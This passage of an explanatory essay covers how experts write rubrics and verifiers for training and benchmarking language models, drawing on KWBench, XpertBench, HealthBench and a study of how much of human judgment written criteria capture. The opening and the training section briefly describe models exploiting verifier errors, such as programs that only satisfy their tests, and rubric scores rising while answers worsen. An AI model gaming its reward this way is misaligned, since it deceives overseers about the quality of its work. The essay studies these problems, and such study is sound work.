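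Expert systems also had errors, such as the suspect soybean rule for root rot, that could go unnoticed until someone compared the rules with enough cases. Training reveals a verifier's errors much sooner, as long as someone reads the rewarded attempts.

Exploits are easiest to find where they do the most damage. On the hard task, where a third of the rewarded attempts are exploits, an expert who reads eight rewarded attempts at random has a 96% chance of seeing at least one exploit. On the easier task, where the share is 3%, the expert would have to read about 92 for a similar chance. But these figures hold only if the expert can recognise an exploit on sight. An engineer can usually see that a program does nothing except satisfy its tests, but a lawyer may need an hour to find that a confidently written memo gets the law wrong.

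Correcting a verifier also doesn't correct a model already trained against it. When MYCIN's builders fixed a rule, the next consultation used the corrected rule. But a model that has learned to exploit a verifier's error keeps that behavior until its developers train it further or return to an earlier version.

Some repairs need little expert input. *RubricArmor* (2026) fixes defects in rubrics before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each training step, so the rubric keeps changing. With either method, someone must still decide what a good answer is. Brown leaves three questions to the human expert: whether the behaviour is good, whether it serves the intended goal, and whether it is an acceptable way to reach that goal.

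*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee et al., 2026) shows how much reading this can take. In this project on Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic, native speakers wrote criteria from their own ideal answers before any of the models under test had responded. They then read 302 model answers to 103 questions and added penalties for the particular mistakes in each, such as an invented proverb. The penalties had to be written afresh for each answer, although the original criteria could stay the same for every model.

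No expert can do that for every attempt in a training run, so a repair has to cover mistakes the expert hasn't seen. The expert has to describe the mistake in general terms, then check that the new criterion doesn't fail good work. A model judge also has to be able to apply it. In the Arabic project, four of the five model judges were more lenient than the native speakers, and the judges struggled most with criteria that depended on a native speaker's unstated sense of the culture.

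## How are verifiers written for work that needs judgment?

For legal memos and other work that an ordinary program can't check, the usual verifier is a rubric. An expert lists the criteria for good work, a model checks whether an attempt meets each one, and a formula combines the results into a score.

### From marks to a score

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models with this formula:

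*score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)*

Here *k* is the number of criteria, *c* is 1 if the attempt meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is the criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1, whether the rubric has seven criteria or twenty.

The simplest rubric is a check against a known answer. It has one criterion of weight 1, so the score is *c₁*, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The verifier for the altered ledger works this way, with a program as the judge. The same training algorithm works with a longer rubric because it still receives one number per attempt.

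Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score out of ten. The rubric's writer then doesn't have to choose numerical weights, and this method trained slightly better models. But nobody can see how the judge weighed the criteria against each other.

### Scoring two answers

Suppose a company in England asks whether it can enforce a clause that bars a former sales assistant from working for any competitor in the country for two years. Here are two invented answers.

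Answer A: "Probably not. A court will enforce the clause only if it protects a legitimate interest, such as your customer contacts, and goes no further than necessary. Two years across the whole country is likely too much for a sales assistant."

Answer B: "Yes. She signed the contract, so you will win. The clause must protect a legitimate interest and go no further than necessary. A court can delete words that go too far, but it can't rewrite the clause. She must also keep your trade secrets confidential."

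The rubric below is also invented, but it uses the weights from Gunjal and colleagues: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the test of legitimate interest and necessity | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Concludes that the clause is probably too wide | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains that a court may delete words but not rewrite the clause | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
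| Mentions another protection, such as confidentiality | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Avoids promising a result | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **2.9 ÷ 3.9 = 0.74** | **2.0 ÷ 3.9 = 0.51** |

The rubric ranks the answers correctly, so training on these two attempts would move the model towards A. But B gets more than half the marks for advice that could lead the company into a hopeless lawsuit.

Whoever wrote this rubric had to know the law, foresee that a careless adviser would promise a win, and decide that the conclusion matters more than the tip about trade secrets. The second criterion also states the answer, so the writer had to decide the case before anyone could score advice on it. But the writer never had to explain how to get from the facts to that conclusion.

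### Working backwards from the mistake

*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) describes in unusual detail how to write such a rubric. The benchmark has 223 professional tasks in areas such as contract negotiation, fraud analysis and clinical pharmacy. In most of them, the obvious reading of the situation is wrong.

In one task, a manager wants a performance improvement plan for a senior engineer. Three colleagues have quit because of him, he once sued a former employer for wrongful termination, and nobody else understands three of the company's critical systems. Such plans normally include goals that depend on colleagues, such as taking part in code reviews. This plan may be used as evidence in court, where the engineer could say that his colleagues refused to cooperate. One criterion therefore requires that he be able to meet every goal on his own. A grader with no legal training could apply that criterion,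 but only someone who had foreseen a possible lawsuit would have written it.

Before drafting any criteria, Maloo consulted practitioners, who went through each task and explained what they would notice first, which mistakes are common, and how a senior person's response would differ from a merely competent one. The notes record the expert's reasoning, the one insight that separates a right analysis from a plausible wrong one, the likely errors, and the facts that a good response must pick up. Across the benchmark they come to about 5,800 items. The rubric then takes shape in three stages:

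1. The notes serve as the specification. The insight and the likely errors determine what the rubric must test.
2. At least three language models each draft five criteria for each of three tiers: mandatory, good-to-have and ideal.
3. Maloo picks and combines the best drafts, and makes the rubric harder if a response with the predicted errors would still pass the mandatory tier.

Maloo drafts under 20 constraints. The ten main ones amount to this:

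- Each criterion tests one thing, and no two criteria test the same thing.
- Criteria refer to facts in the task, not to general good practice.
- They ask the response to explain why something is so, and to propose an action instead of only acknowledging a risk.
- The key insight is always mandatory.
- At least 40% of the criteria concern solutions, and some test whether the response deals with trade-offs.
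- If the task assigns a senior role, at least one criterion tests for thinking that only an experienced person would show.
- No criterion demands a calculation that a real practitioner wouldn't bother with.

A careful editor could enforce some of these constraints in any subject. Others need an expert, because nobody can require the key insight without having had it. For a task about announcing layoffs, a weak early criterion checked only whether the response identifies the remaining staff as the audience. The improved version also requires the reason, so its author had to know that the company's future depends on these staff and that they may leave.

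The score has a gate. A response that fails any of the five mandatory criteria gets zero. Otherwise,

*score = 0.40 + 0.35 × share of good-to-have criteria met + 0.25 × share of ideal criteria met*

If the conclusion about the non-compete clause were mandatory, answer B would score 0 instead of 0.51. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the 16 models that Maloo tested, met every mandatory criterion on only 27.9% of tasks, though newer models may well do better. On the tasks where Opus scored zero, it still met about 60% of the good-to-have criteria, so a plain weighted sum would have given it a lot of credit for competent work on the wrong problem.

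It is less clear that the gate always sets the right requirement. The practitioners confirmed that the scenarios and the reasoning were realistic, but Maloo made the final choice of criteria, and no human experts have taken the test. In one task, a company is running out of money and 42 of its 50 employees have asked for a shared pay cut. A response that doesn't choose layoffs scores zero. Maloo's reason is that a 40% pay cut would drive away the best staff first. That is a reasonable argument, but some experienced executives would surely choose the pay cut and fail the task.

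### Fifteen to forty criteria per task

*Xpertbench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) spreads the work over far more people. The benchmark, built at the Chinese company ByteDance, has 1,346 tasks in seven fields, including law, finance, medicine and education. The expert who proposes a task also supplies the background and a reference answer. A language model drafts a rubric from these, and that expert or another in the field revises the draft into the final version. Most tasks have 15 to 40 criteria, called checkpoints, though the averages in each field are between 15 and 19.

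Each criterion must cover a single requirement, specify exactly what the response should contain, and be clearly true or false of that response. The expert labels each criterion essential, important or optional and gives it a weight from 1 to 10. A second expert in the field reviews every criterion and its weight, and sends back any that are inadequate. Senior experts spot-check about 30% of the tasks.

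| What the expert has to know already | In KWBench | In XpertBench |
|---|---|---|
| The insight | A field in the notes, then a mandatory criterion | The reference answer |
| The traps | Likely errors, listed before any model attempts the task | No separate list, so they depend on the expert's criteria |
| The order of importance | Three tiers and a gate | Three labels and a weight from 1 to 10 |

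XpertBench includes only tasks with clearly definable success criteria and excludes those that relied on subjective preference. This selection favours rubrics, so XpertBench shows that experts can write detailed criteria for a good deal of professional work, but not what share of their work that is.

Experts also had to show the judge how to apply the rubric. They marked one model's response to a task and gave a reason for every mark, and senior experts checked the marking. The judge then used this as a worked example when it scored other responses. This took so much work that the organisers did it for only 245 of the 1,346 tasks. Even with this help, the judge's rate of agreement with the experts exceeded its rate of disagreement by only 52 percentage points, which would mean agreeing about 76% of the time if there were no ties.

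### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), the best-known rubric benchmark in medicine, contains 5,000 realistic conversations about health. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each physician therefore wrote about 185 criteria on average.

Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. In two examples from *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), a response earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed dose. About 30% of the study's criteria described something to avoid, so the physicians, like Maloo, had to predict mistakes.

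The score is the sum of the points for every criterion the response meets, divided by the maximum possible points. Suppose a rubric gives 7, 5 and 3 points for useful advice and deducts 8 for a dangerous suggestion. A response that earns the 7 and the 5 but includes the dangerous suggestion scores (7 + 5 − 8) ÷ 15 = 0.27. A single response can score below zero. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that every conversation counts equally in the overall average, however many criteria it has.

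The language model GPT-4.1 does the marking. OpenAI reported that it agreed with physicians more closely than physicians agreed with one another, and Agnoli and colleagues found the same when they repeated the comparison on 3,000 examples that physicians had marked. The model's agreement with physicians was 0.707, and the physicians' agreement with one another was 0.681. These are macro-F1 scores, which give equal weight to criteria that a response meets and criteria that it fails. Perfect agreement scores 1, and guessing would score roughly 0.5.

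So the model applies a written criterion about as well as a second physician would. But 0.681 is not high. Even with an explicit criterion and a specific response to judge, the physicians often disagreed about whether the response met the criterion. A written standard evidently still leaves a good deal to the reader's judgment. The comparison also doesn't test whether the physicians wrote the right criteria.

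By late 2026, HealthBench had become less useful for comparing models. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) ran it on eight models, from GPT-6 Astra down to much smaller ones, and left it out of a new medical index because the standard deviation of their scores was at most 4 points. The best models had reached the top of the scale on three other benchmarks that the collaboration rejected, but not on HealthBench. The eight models may be about equally good at HealthBench's conversations, or its criteria may miss the differences between them.

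The index includes HealthBench Professional instead, which has 525 cases based on clinicians' own questions, again with physicians' criteria for each. Its scoring adjusts for the length of the response. These are some of the scores out of 100:

| Model | Patient communication | Clinical decision-making | Medical calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.0 | 63.6 | 56.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8 | 59.5 | 48.4 |
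| Gemini 4 Argon | 64.4 | 52.8 | 54.0 |

The scores for communication and calculation are each based on only a few dozen cases, so small differences in them mean little. But the leading models fall well short of what the physicians asked for, particularly on clinical decisions.

Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench to test the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results, which people already rely on. In September 2026, they entered 3,611 of the benchmark's questions into Google, and the summaries received 38.2% of the available points. The summaries scored much higher on accuracy (54.2%) than on completeness (21.6%), which is unsurprising because they averaged only 283 words. Where the physicians had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of the summaries made it.

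### What training on rubrics achieved

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions. GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each question from a reference answer. The main baseline used a judge that gave each response an overall mark out of ten without a rubric. Training on rubrics raised the HealthBench score by up to 31% relative to that baseline. In a similar experiment with science questions, the gain was 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

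A smaller experiment is more informative about experts, because it used the rubrics that HealthBench's physicians wrote. The researchers trained the same small model on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others.

| How the model learned | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, with no scoring | 20.4% |
| Overall mark from a judge | 23.9% |
| Overall mark from a judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
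| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Scoring a model's attempts worked much better than imitating experts' answers, as the case for verifiers predicts. But a good part of the gain came from the reference answer. Showing it to the judge without any criteria raised the score by nearly 8 points, and the physicians' rubrics raised it only about 3 points more. The model-written rubrics that drew on reference answers did at least as well as the physicians' rubrics, so experts may sometimes be able to supply the answer and let a model write the criteria.

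Weighting the criteria by importance mattered less than one might expect. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels that set the weights, the score rose from 37.2% to 38.8%. Removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%. Crude weights also worked well in Dawes and Corrigan's 1974 formulas. The result for pitfalls may have another explanation. A model wrote these rubrics, and Gunjal and colleagues suspect that it was bad at predicting which mistakes matter. They think such predictions often require human intuition and expertise.

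GPT-4o-mini scored the responses during training and also graded the HealthBench tests, so some of the gain may come from learning to write responses that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The multiple-choice results don't have this problem, but the gain there was smaller. HealthBench also uses rubrics, and training can raise a model's rubric scores while its answers get worse.

In October 2026, researchers at the investment company Vanguard published a study that used much less of the experts' time. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained a small model to rewrite users' questions so that a search engine would find better documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers condensed the explanations into four criteria:

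- The rewrite keeps the user's meaning (weight 0.35).
- It keeps the important names, numbers and dates (0.25).
- It is specific enough to tell similar things apart (0.25).
- It is a clean, single-line query (0.15).

A model judge scored each rubric criterion 0, 1 or 2. Before training, the researchers checked that its scores ranked good and bad rewrites in the order the experts preferred. They combined the rubric score with an automatic measure of whether the search had found the answer. In the test, they counted how often one of the top three documents contained the answer.

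| Query | Answer in the top three documents |
|---|---|
| The user's own question | 71.9% |
| Rewrite, trained on pass or fail | 68.0% |
| Rewrite, trained on a graded search score | 71.9% |
| Rewrite, trained on the graded score and the rubric | 73.6% to 74.0% |

The study's headline gain of 6 points is over the model trained on pass or fail, which did worse than using the user's original question. The gain over the original question is about 2 points. With 9,000 test questions, this gain is probably not due to chance, and it held for all three ways of balancing the rubric against the search score. Two other models that had not been given the rubric also rated the resulting answers slightly higher. The study is weak evidence about finance, because its questions came from Natural Questions, a general-knowledge collection.

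The expert criteria also helped in a way that a finer score alone did not. Under pass-or-fail scoring, only 6.5% of the groups of attempts had any differences in score for the model to learn from. The graded search score raised this share to 41.4% with no help from experts, but the rewrites still found answers no more often than the original questions did. Adding the experts' rubric improved the rewrites, though it hardly changed this share.

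### Is this knowledge engineering again?

In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of research on rubrics, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call rubric writing "a process of knowledge externalization". That description also fits the knowledge engineering of the 1980s, and most of the methods are similar too. Maloo's practitioners explained their thinking as they went through a case, much as experts once did for protocol analysis. XpertBench's experts correct a draft, as d'Agapeyeff's did when he found that people criticise rules more easily than they write them. The Vanguard researchers asked for judgments on examples first and reasons afterwards.

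Criteria are supposed to differ from rules mainly by describing the result rather than the method. This is true of the engineer's improvement plan, since "he can meet every goal on his own" doesn't specify how to find such goals. But many criteria prescribe a method, and they tend to do so when the result alone is hard to judge. One question in the medical training set of Gunjal and colleagues asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. An essential criterion requires the response to multiply the base deficit by the patient's weight and by 0.3. That could almost be a rule from MYCIN, and a model that reached a safe dose in another way would lose marks. Maloo's requirement that responses explain their reasons has a similar effect.

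Rubrics also don't have to be as complete as rules. An expert system with a missing rule could give a wrong answer or none, but a rubric with a missing criterion can often still be enough to identify the better of two attempts. The five criteria for the non-compete clause don't mention the assistant's access to customers, which a court would care about, but they still rank A above B. How incomplete a rubric can be and still work depends on how much of the experts' judgment its criteria leave out.

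The biggest change from expert systems is that a model with background knowledge of the field now interprets what the expert writes. Maloo's judge, for example, passes a response that describes misaligned incentives without using the technical term. An expert can write "explains why the deadline matters" and expect the model to apply it sensibly, though HealthBench shows that even physicians don't always interpret a criterion the same way.

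Criteria for different tasks are independent, so a new criterion for one medical question doesn't affect the scoring of another. In MYCIN, by contrast, changing one rule could cause errors on cases the system had previously handled correctly.

The drawback of this independence is that most criteria work for only one task, whereas a MYCIN rule applied to every patient who met its conditions. Gunjal and colleagues tried using one general rubric for all their questions, with criteria such as being concise and containing correct information, but it worked poorly because it missed what each question required. Vanguard's four criteria worked for 79,000 training questions because rewriting a search query is nearly the same job each time. For varied work such as medical advice or legal memos, someone has to write a new rubric for each task.

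Chen and colleagues consider cost the fundamental limitation of rubrics that experts write by hand. If an expert needed an hour per rubric, writing rubrics for the 20,000 medical questions that Gunjal and colleagues used would take about ten person-years. That is far less than the 180 person-years spent building XCON, and a large AI laboratory could easily afford it. But XCON's rules stayed in use for as long as someone maintained them, whereas a model stops learning from a rubric once all its attempts at the question get the same score.

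## How much of expert judgment do written criteria miss?

If experts cannot fully explain what makes work good, rubrics will be hard to write for the same reason expert-system rules were. A large collection of real decisions makes this testable. If a model trained on past decisions predicts new ones much better than written criteria do, the criteria have missed something.

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, published in October 2026, a team based mainly at Stanford University ran this test on 2.8 million texts from seven fields, using 317 million judgments of them. The judgments were decisions that people had already made, such as whether a software project merged a pull request, a conference accepted a paper, a federal agency responded to a public comment, or readers upvoted a joke. The researchers turned these into 42 tasks, each of which is to tell the texts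 that succeeded from the ones that didn't.

### Programs, criteria and direct training

The researchers built up to three predictors for each task:

- The **program model** uses only measurements that an ordinary program can make. For a pull request, one program counts the tests that failed before the change and pass after it. For a story, another looks at paragraph lengths and at whether verbs become more frequent, as a rough sign of rising action.
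- The **criteria model** adds rubric criteria, which a model judge scores. A story's criteria include whether the rhythm holds up when someone reads it aloud. A mathematical answer's include whether every step is justified.
- The **full model** is a small language model trained directly on the texts and their outcomes, which makes it a learned reward model. The researchers trained it with and without the criteria scores and kept whichever version did better.

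The criteria model learned from the outcomes how much weight to give each criterion. Language models proposed most of the criteria by comparing texts that had succeeded with texts that had failed, and the researchers also drew on about 53,000 criteria that people had published in rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. Having the outcomes gave the criteria an advantage over most real rubrics, since a lawyer who writes a rubric for memos rarely has thousands of marked memos to learn from. But no expert wrote criteria for the study, and an experienced lawyer might think of something that neither the models nor the published lists contain.

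The study measures each predictor by its AUC. This is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. These are the results for upvotes on short stories that people post to an online writing forum:

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Program model | 0.609 |
| Criteria model | 0.665 |
| Full model | 0.792 |

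To compare tasks, the researchers calculate how much of the full model's advantage over guessing the criteria account for:

*articulable share = (AUC of criteria model − 0.5) ÷ (AUC of full model − 0.5)*

For the stories this is 0.165 ÷ 0.292, or 57%. The other 43% is the articulability gap, the part that the full model can predict but the criteria can't. The same calculation for the program model gives 37%. The 20-point difference between 57% and 37% is the verifiability gap, the part that people can put into words but an ordinary program can't check.

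These are shares of what the full model predicts, not of everything readers care about. The full model ranks about one pair of stories in five the wrong way round. Some of these errors are surely due to chance and personal taste, but some may be due to shared standards that the model doesn't capture.

### Estimating the criteria that nobody found

A gap could simply mean that the researchers had not found enough criteria. For the stories, the AUC rose from 0.607 with 8 criteria to 0.665 with 144, and the curve was levelling off at about 0.668. Because such curves can be misleading, the researchers also estimated how much continued searching could add for ten tasks.

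They borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to see. If half the animals in the latest catch belong to new species, many more species are probably out there. The researchers searched for criteria in rounds and recorded what share of the last round's proposals were new. Then

*most that undiscovered criteria could add = gain from the search × new share ÷ (1 − new share)*

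For joke upvotes, the search raised the criteria model's AUC from 0.689 to 0.721, a gain of 0.032, and 40% of the last round's proposals were new. Undiscovered criteria could therefore add about 0.032 × 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.021, which would bring the criteria model to 0.742, still below the full model's 0.760. For the BBC's list of most-read articles, the gain was 0.041 and 61% of the last round's proposals were new, so undiscovered criteria could add 0.064. The criteria model trails the full model by only 0.045 on that task, so more searching might close the gap.

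The gap could also disappear on three other tasks, including whether journalists pick up a press release. It remains on story upvotes, joke upvotes, citations of academic papers and agencies' responses to public comments.

The method assumes that a search tends to find the most valuable criteria first. The researchers checked this by treating earlier searches as if they had stopped partway through. The estimate after one round of the BBC search was too low, but later estimates held up. A search could still have missed a rare and very valuable criterion, but to close the gap for stories, that criterion would have to be worth at least 22 times as much as the best whole round of the search.

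In the final rounds, roughly half the proposed criteria were still new, but the new ones barely improved the predictions. Someone extending a rubric will always find more to add, and can easily mistake this for progress.

A better judge could also narrow the gap by applying the same criteria more accurately. The researchers tried several open models as judges and estimated that an ideal judge would raise the AUC by at most 0.031. They extrapolated from models well below the best available in late 2026, but most of the gap for stories would remain even if the true limit were several times higher.

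### Results by field

The study has a usable full model for 28 of the 42 tasks. The articulable shares below follow from its AUCs.

| Field | Tasks | Median articulable share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 5 | 92% | 72% to 100% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 91% | 74% to 95% |
| Journalism | 4 | 88% | 68% to 95% |
| Law and policy | 2 | 86% | 85% to 88% |
| Humour | 5 | 85% | 68% to 96% |
| Fiction | 5 | 66% | 27% to 100% |
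| Academic papers | 3 | 61% | 58% to 64% |

In five of the seven fields, written criteria typically capture at least 85% of what the full model predicts. That is much more than one would expect from Polanyi's remarks about faces.

The largest gap in software is 28%, for whether a project merges a pull request. That figure is provisional because the researchers trained the full model for this task differently from the others and plan to redo it. The gaps for answers on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask each other questions, are only 8% to 12%. A larger gap for pull requests would make sense, because an answer has to solve one person's problem, while a change to a project also has to suit the existing code and the people who maintain it. METR's maintainers rejected some working patches for this kind of reason.

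In mathematics the gaps range from about 5% to 26%, and the largest is for readers' votes on answers. Programs that check correctness hardly predicted which answer the asker would accept, with an AUC of at most 0.55. Criteria about clear and complete reasoning reached about 0.65. These results are not evidence against proof checkers, which establish whether a proof is right, because the tasks here are about which answers people like.

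One of the study's summaries groups humour with fiction and academic papers as a field with large gaps, while another calls it highly articulable. The full results explain the difference, since humour has the third-largest gap, but at 15% it is close to law's 14% and far below fiction's 34%. Humour stands out because programs can check so little of it. In the median humour task, the program model accounts for only 30% of what the full model predicts, compared with 85% for the criteria model.

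One of the two strongest criteria for joke upvotes is misdirection followed by a reveal, which is part of comic theory. The other is how shareable the joke is. A knowledge engineer would have asked a comedian to explain the second criterion further, since people upvote and share jokes for much the same reasons. It works only because the model judge can already predict what people share. Some of humour's 85% articulable share is therefore knowledge that the judge supplied and nobody stated. That is fine for training, where the judge only has to get the score right, but it means that a high articulable share doesn't show that people have put their standards into words.

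The 27% for fiction comes from a task of predicting which posts moderators removed from four online forums combined. The criteria predicted removals much better when the researchers fitted them to each forum separately. The AUC was 0.84 for the forum about books, compared with 0.61 for the four together. The criteria could capture each forum's standard fairly well, but the forums needed different weights.

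The gaps also depend on who is judging. They were smallest where editors or judges choose a few winners from a pool, and about twice as large for readers' votes and for decisions to accept or reject. The study found no gap for one magazine's annual list of the best very short stories, compared with 43% for readers' votes on stories. This is encouraging for professional work, where an expert's opinion usually matters more than a crowd's. However, the gap for readers' votes tended to be larger for longer texts, which is less encouraging for long documents such as legal memos.

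### Is the gap tacit knowledge?

The researchers tested other explanations for the gap and ruled out several, but they say this is not enough to show that the gap is tacit knowledge "as a person holds it". Some of the gap is clearly not tacit knowledge.

Story upvotes depend heavily on timing. A story's posting time and how early it came among the replies to a prompt are alone enough to predict its upvotes with an AUC of 0.829, which is higher than the full model's AUC from the text. Among stories posted at similar points, the gap was about 30% smaller.

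For citations, the researchers also told the criteria model how well cited the most similar papers were, which closed 46% of the gap. A researcher who knows which subjects are in fashion has information that a rubric about the paper leaves out, but that information isn't an unspoken standard of quality.

For thirteen tasks, the researchers also removed the part of the full model's score that they could predict from irrelevant features, such as length or posting time. After this correction, the full model still beat the criteria on only three tasks. The correction is probably too harsh, because longer stories may also be better, and the method removes the effect of that quality along with the effect of length. But the exact size of the gaps remains very uncertain, and the researchers do not treat the gap for accepted papers as settled.

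The researchers also tested whether written descriptions could capture what the criteria had missed. A language model described each story in about 60 words, without knowing the story's upvote count or the criteria. The researchers then trained a model on these descriptions. Its advantage over the criteria was 77% as large as that of a model trained on the stories themselves.

So most of what the criteria missed about a story can be put into words, but a description of a story doesn't explain how to judge it. The description might mention a comic twist, but nobody wrote down when readers enjoy one, so the trained model had to learn that from tens of thousands of examples.

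The study's main limitation for this question is that it predicts votes, acceptances and prizes, which reflect quality only loosely. None of the 42 tasks involves judging whether a memo gave sound advice or a financial model was right. The gaps might be smaller for professional work, because it has a definite purpose, or larger, because its faults are harder to see.

### Criteria that change during marking

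In practice, people write criteria by reading some examples, drafting a list and revising it, without millions of past decisions to work from. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine software practitioners do this with an early tool called EvalGen. A language model had listed the people, companies and other named things in 100 tweets, and the practitioners had to set up automatic checks of its output. The tool suggested criteria, which they could edit. They then gave some outputs a thumbs up or down, and the tool chose the checks that best matched their grades.

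The practitioners kept changing their criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues called criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two of them began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most of the items were proper nouns. Another participant was unsure whether the model should list Nike when the tweet contained only the hashtag "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

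Two practitioners had the same criterion, that the output should contain no hashtags, but meant different things by it. One wanted the model to leave out Nike if it appeared only as a hashtag, while the other wanted Nike listed without the # symbol. The tool gave both a program that looked for the symbol, which suited only the second practitioner.

Drift also makes the grades less reliable. One participant said twice that they had failed an output they thought was fine because they wanted to be consistent with their earlier grades. A verifier tuned to such grades would apply a standard that the grader had already abandoned.

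Shankar and colleagues concluded that people cannot fully settle their criteria before they judge real outputs. Their study is not enough to establish that, because it had only nine participants, who worked in sessions of about an hour on a task that most of them had not chosen. Some of the drift in their criteria may have come from getting to know the task. But d'Agapeyeff's bankers showed much the same drift in the 1980s.

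If drift stops after enough examples, it only adds work, and rubric writers can plan for that. The Stanford-led study later tested this idea, though with language models in place of human graders. For each of five tasks, a model read 150 texts on which the criteria model and the full model had disagreed. The full model was right about most of them. The model reading the texts then wrote 16 or 17 new criteria to capture the difference. Adding these barely changed the predictions, and criteria written from a random selection of texts did about as well. At least for a model, reviewing the mistakes did not reveal what the written criteria had missed.

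Some of the texts that the criteria misjudged suggest why. For answers on a mathematics question site, the criteria favor complete, self-contained derivations. But only 19% of the accepted answers they underrated were complete derivations, compared with 56% of similar accepted answers they rated well. The underrated answers were more often hints that left the rest to the person asking. One popular answer only named the key fact, in two short sentences.

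A mathematician could easily write the criterion "gives a hint when a hint is enough", but it is hard to know when a hint is enough, because that depends on the question and on who is asking. The criterion about complete derivations helps with most answers, but the list does not record how its importance changes from one answer to the next.

The education researcher Royce Sadler argued in 2009 that this is a general problem with marking students' work against criteria fixed in advance. A teacher may judge an essay mediocre even though it does well on every criterion, or excellent even though it does badly on several. Teachers also notice qualities that are not on the list when a particular essay has them or conspicuously lacks them. In Sadler's view, any list is a selection from a much larger stock of possible criteria, and which ones matter depends partly on the work being marked.

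The Stanford-led team cites research in which markers and reviewers judged the work as a whole, then used the stated criteria to justify their verdict. If experts often work this way, the criteria they list when asked will be sincere and sensible but won't determine the grades they give. Sadler's argument applies most strongly to a general marking scheme used for every essay. A rubric for a single task leaves graders less to decide because it can include the particular facts and traps of that task, as Maloo's did for the engineer's improvement plan.

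### When criteria conflict

Even a complete list of criteria may not determine which of two attempts is better. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a visitor who asks how to get to campus. Response A says that the visitor can walk or take the bus, and that walking is free. Response B briefly recommends one option. The rubric lists four criteria but not how much each one matters. The last two columns show possible sets of weights.

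| Criterion | A | B | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions the cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

With the first weights A wins by 0.70 to 0.30, and with the second B wins by the same margin. Both sets of weights fit the rubric equally well, so everyone could agree on all eight scores and still disagree about the winner.

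When each of two responses is better on some criterion and the rubric gives no weights, a judge that names a winner has added its own assumption. Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to measure how often this happens. In its simplest version, the judge sees only which response did better on each of five criteria. The instructions say that a response wins if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each response is better on something, the judge must say that the rubric doesn't decide, and it must not invent weights or count how many criteria each response wins.

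Six open models, running without step-by-step reasoning, handled every clear win and every tie correctly. But they picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts, depending on the model. Many of these choices changed when the researchers swapped the order of the responses. In all 577 choices that stayed the same, the models had picked the response that was better on more criteria, a rule the instructions had forbidden.

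Models that reasoned first made this mistake in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. But a model cannot work out by reasoning a trade-off that the rubric leaves out. GPT-6.1-sol, a much stronger model, read the actual responses with no rule for resolving conflicts. It failed to state the assumption behind its verdict in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

Numerical weights explicitly settle nearly every conflict between a rubric's criteria. But someone has to choose the weights, and experts already found such numbers hard to assign in MYCIN's day. Pan and colleagues suggest a less demanding approach, in which the rubric's author states only what is definitely true of the weights and a program checks whether every set of weights consistent with those statements gives the same winner.

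In the invented example about the non-compete clause, answer A reached the right conclusion and avoided promising a result, while answer B explained what a court may delete and mentioned confidentiality. A lawyer might struggle to choose between a weight of 1.0 and 0.8 for the conclusion, but could still say confidently that it matters more than B's two extra points together. In that case, A wins whatever the exact weights are. If the lawyer has no such firm opinion, the program would report that the rubric doesn't settle which answer is better.

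People also use judgment to score each criterion, even when the criteria don't conflict. Pan and colleagues used existing data in which people had compared responses on several criteria and given an overall verdict. On 2,707 comparisons where one response was better on some criteria and worse on none, a person's own scores contradicted their overall verdict 0.6% of the time. With the average scores of other people who had judged the same responses, the error rate rose to 28.8%. Most of the error therefore came from people scoring the same response differently on the same criterion, though the 0.6% may be low partly because people adjusted their scores to fit their verdicts.

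### Training on an incomplete rubric

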